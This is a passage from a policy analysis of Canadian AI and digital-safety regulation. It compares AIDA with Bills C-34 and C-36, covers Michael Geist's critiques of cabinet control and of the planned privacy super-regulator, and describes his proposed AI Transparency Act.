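Jim Balsillie questioned the need for a new regulator. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he said that data and AI "hang out together" and that Parliament should consider putting the AI commissioner inside the Privacy Commissioner's office, with greater powers and resources. He opposed a tribunal, which he thought would only add a step before the courts. Some participants in the Dais discussion also favoured using the existing office. With the existing office in charge, AI enforcement would have started with an experienced staff and a head whom the industry minister could not dismiss. The same office could also have handled both the photographs and the biased ranking in the hiring case.

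Balsillie's condition about powers and resources was essential, because the office was short of staff and its findings were not binding. But much of AIDA had little to do with privacy. A medical chatbot, for example, can give dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data, and privacy investigators have no special ability to judge that advice. The government has since moved in the other direction on privacy, with a bill that would give private-sector enforcement to a new commission, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

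None of these designs would have guaranteed enough money, because in Canada the government proposes public spending even for agents of Parliament. But an independent commissioner could have told Parliament that the minister's budget was too small much more easily than an official in ISED could. Geist was able to compare the AI office's $5.1 million with the Privacy Commissioner's $25 million because the Privacy Commissioner had publicly stated how much more his office needed.

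## Geist on the Digital Safety Commission

In June 2026 the government proposed a technology regulator outside the industry department. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to oversee social media platforms and AI chatbots that can simulate a friend or a therapist. Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, introduced it on 10 June. Five days later Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, which would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner to the same commission and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission.

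Neither bill would revive AIDA. C-34 would not apply to the hypothetical Toronto company, because a hiring tool is neither a social media service nor a companion chatbot. C-36 would apply mainly to how the company handles applicants' personal information. But the Commission is the closest thing to an AI regulator that the government has proposed since AIDA died.

MPs began debating C-34 on 21 October. Geist reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that by early November it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. Miller and Geist appeared there on 1 December. C-36 has moved more slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed no debate on it by the summer.

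### Cabinet's hold on the Commission

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years, and could remove them only for cause. C-36 would fix the number at five. These members would have much more job security than AIDA's commissioner. But unlike with the Privacy Commissioner, Parliament would have no vote on their appointment or removal, and a member who wanted a second term would have some reason to please the government.

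The bill divides the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it under C-34 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the members and the chairperson, and setting members' pay | Cabinet |
| Suspending or removing a member | Cabinet |
| Charging companies for the Commission's costs | Cabinet |
| Setting the number of users that brings a service under the Act | Cabinet |
| Adding smaller services that pose a significant risk | Cabinet |
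| Naming the platforms that must refuse accounts to under-16s | Cabinet |
| Exempting a platform from that age limit | Commission, using any criteria cabinet sets |
| Setting safety features and standards for age checks | Commission |
| Ordering a company to comply | Commission |

The responsible minister, by default the Minister of Canadian Heritage, could request reports and demand information needed for new regulations. The minister would also have to approve the Commission's agreements with other federal departments. The bill gives ministers no power to tell the Commission how to decide a case.

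The Commission could spend the charges that companies pay, which would partly protect it from budget cuts. But cabinet would decide whether to impose the charges and how to calculate them, and the Commission could spend the money only on its digital safety work. Its privacy work would still depend on ordinary government funding, the kind that provided $5.1 million for AIDA's commissioner.

The new regulator's power to make orders is the largest improvement on AIDA, which left the decisive orders to the minister. Global News reported that the regulator could also fine companies up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. Cabinet would exert its influence earlier, by deciding which companies the law covers.

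Suppose a Canadian startup runs a companion chatbot with fewer users than the threshold, and parents report that it encouraged their son to harm himself. The Commission cannot order the startup to make the chatbot safer until cabinet designates the service by regulation. If the government has invested in the startup and would rather not burden it, cabinet can decline to designate the service without giving reasons. A minister could have protected a company in a similar way under AIDA by declining to issue an order. Cabinet would have less room to do this under C-34, because larger chatbots would come under the Act automatically once cabinet had set the threshold.

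The Commission would be weakest at the start, because the chairperson alone would act as the Commission, with all its powers, until at least two other members are in office. Matt Hatfield, the executive director of OpenMedia, asked the heritage committee to require a full quorum before the body can act. According to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the group also wants MPs from all parties to vet nominees. It argues that the Privacy Commissioner's office is better insulated from government because of its structure, and the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, because of its funding. A quorum would be the easiest of these changes to make, and it matters because the early rules will shape what companies build.

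### The transfer of privacy enforcement

Geist's sharpest criticism concerned C-36. On the day Solomon introduced it, Geist wrote in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026) that the bill would create a "digital super-regulator" and bring "a serious downgrade in independence". Companies would answer to a member of the Commission whom cabinet had designated as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, rather than to an agent of Parliament. The Privacy Commissioner would remain responsible only for the law that covers the federal government's handling of personal information. Geist thought a change this large needed a long public consultation.

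Geist did not object to an industry minister being in charge of privacy legislation. He noted that industry ministers had led it since 1998, while an independent watchdog enforced it. He valued the fact that the watchdog reported directly to Parliament. This is the clearest indication of what he may have meant by "independent enforcement" in 2023, although he was writing about privacy, not AIDA.

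Geist also argued that privacy is too broad a subject for a regulator of online content, since the law covers banks, airlines, insurers and retailers. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) partly supports this concern. It would create a privacy division made up of the new commissioner and at least one other member, who could keep other duties. Geist described this division as the tribunal that would impose penalties, but the bill gives the power to make compliance orders to the Commission as a whole, which may delegate it to some of its members but not to the privacy commissioner. This is fairer to the company because the investigator doesn't judge the case, but it also means that members who work mostly on social media regulation could decide whether a bank had misused its customers' data.

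As far as Geist could tell, no comparable democracy makes one body responsible for both data protection and online content. EU countries must have an independent data protection authority, and they assign online content to a separate coordinator. Britain divides the work between the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Australia also has two regulators, which signed an agreement in April 2026 to coordinate on age checks. Geist asked whether, under the Canadian plan, the EU would maintain its finding that Canada protects personal data adequately, since that finding requires an independent authority.

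C-36 would also repeal a section that C-34 had just proposed, which requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before it sets rules for age verification and to give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. The government can reply that a body with its own privacy commissioner doesn't need outside advice on privacy. But an outside adviser can object publicly to a plan that colleagues inside the Commission might settle among themselves.

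The government's main argument is that the two jobs overlap. Officials briefing reporters gave the example of children's data, which raises both privacy and platform design questions, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Canada's new privacy regulator*, reports that the government wants coherence on matters such as deepfakes and age checks. A face scan that keeps a child off a platform, for example, is both a safety measure and a collection of sensitive data, and a single regulator could approve or reject it in one decision. Two regulators might give a company conflicting instructions, although British regulators deal with this risk by issuing joint statements.

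Solomon has put more emphasis on enforcement. At the ALL IN conference in Montréal in September, he promised "a regulator with teeth" that could hold large technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines", as BetaKit reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026). Fines could be that large for the largest companies, since 3% of $100 billion in revenue is $3 billion. The new powers would be a big change, but Parliament could give them to the existing Privacy Commissioner, so only the overlap argument supports moving enforcement to another body.

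Officials also said setting up the Commission could take up to 18 months after C-34 becomes law, with the Privacy Commissioner staying in charge during a transition, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. The new body would then have to match the experience of an office that has enforced the private-sector law for more than two decades.

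JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) reported that Philippe Dufresne, the current Privacy Commissioner, welcomed C-36 for strengthening privacy and said he would assess the bill before making recommendations to Parliament. He did not join Geist in opposing the plan.

Two provisions of C-36 recall AIDA's dual role. The new privacy commissioner would have to consider, among other factors, "the importance of supporting economic growth, competition and innovation". This partly addresses Hadfield's worry about independent commissioners without giving the office the job of promoting the industry. More troubling, the Commission would have to consult the minister when it writes guidance on enforcement, including on when to open a case. That minister would be the Minister of Industry unless cabinet chose someone else, and would have a say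 in which kinds of cases the Commission pursues but could not decide them.

### Fifty decisions left for later

Geist is more favourable to C-34. He told the heritage committee that it provides "a strong foundation" for holding platforms to account, particularly through its duties to act responsibly and to protect children. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he objects that it leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. The bill does not specify which platforms it covers, what design features they need or what would earn an exemption from the age limit.

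The gaps are somewhat less uniform than the total suggests. The bill lists exactly 31 items on which the Commission may make regulations, from safety features for children to how a company must publish notice of its own violation. Parliament has no reason to settle the latter. Even so, the bill does not make clear whether the age limit applies to a given platform or what protection a child would get.

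When an MP asked Miller what standards a platform would have to meet for an exemption, he answered that the way to protect children was to have a regulator that could write such guidelines. Geist called this "a bug, not a feature" in *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026). Another MP said that a bill covering every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. Miller is right about technical standards, because methods of checking age change quickly and a regulator can update a rule faster than Parliament can amend a law. But the need for speed is a weak reason to leave out the criteria for an exemption, which determine how long the ban lasts for each platform. Miller himself suggested that the committee might write them.

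The age limit could take effect before the Commission has set the standards for exemptions. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to issue rules or guidance. Geist warned that millions of Canadians would have to prove their age before any platform could obtain an exemption. Cabinet could prevent this by waiting for the standards, since it decides which platforms the limit covers and when each provision takes effect, but it is not required to wait. Geist recommended removing the age limit. If the committee wanted an incentive for safer platforms, he said, it should write the standards into the Act and restrict young people's access only where platforms fail to meet them.

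Geist had made a similar complaint about AIDA, but AIDA left cabinet and the minister to fill the gaps, while C-34 leaves most of them to the regulator. This reduces ministers' control but weakens the democratic reply to Hadfield, which depended on politicians making the rules. The Commission would write many of the rules, investigate companies and penalise those that broke them. Its members would have more power than AIDA's commissioner and would answer to voters even less directly.

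Moving a regulator out of the industry department therefore solves only part of the problem that AIDA's critics identified. It takes individual orders away from a minister who promotes the industry, but it does not settle the rules or supply experienced staff, and cabinet can still choose all the members. Geist's criticisms of the two bills suggest a different arrangement, in which Parliament settles the main rules and a body that reports directly to Parliament enforces them.

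### Geist's AI Transparency Act

Geist now proposes a much narrower AI law than AIDA. In September 2026 he answered a government consultation with *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*. The Act would require AI companies to publish their policies on safety and on escalating concerns, be transparent about the works in their training data, and report annually on government and police demands for user data. He considers transparency the most practical and widely supported foundation for AI regulation, and links the lack of it to the public's low trust in AI.

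Geist does not think the two June bills fill this gap. He expects C-36 to do little to make automated decisions more transparent until at least 2030, and he argues that C-34's labels for synthetic content don't fully address content that can mislead.

None of the Act's three main requirements would let a regulator order the Toronto company to fix its hiring software. Enforcing the requirements would also take less judgment than enforcing AIDA would have. Anyone can see whether a company has published its safety policy, whereas an official applying AIDA would have had to decide whether a system was biased and what to do about it. A minister would so have fewer chances to quietly favour a company. But someone would still have to check that the disclosures were complete, which requires access to a company's records and enough staff to read them.

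The reports on government demands for user data could also embarrass the government, for example by revealing that the police had asked a chatbot company for thousands of private conversations. An enforcer who depended on cabinet for reappointment would have a reason not to press for full figures, even if they were outside the industry department. An agent of Parliament would be better placed to insist on full figures.
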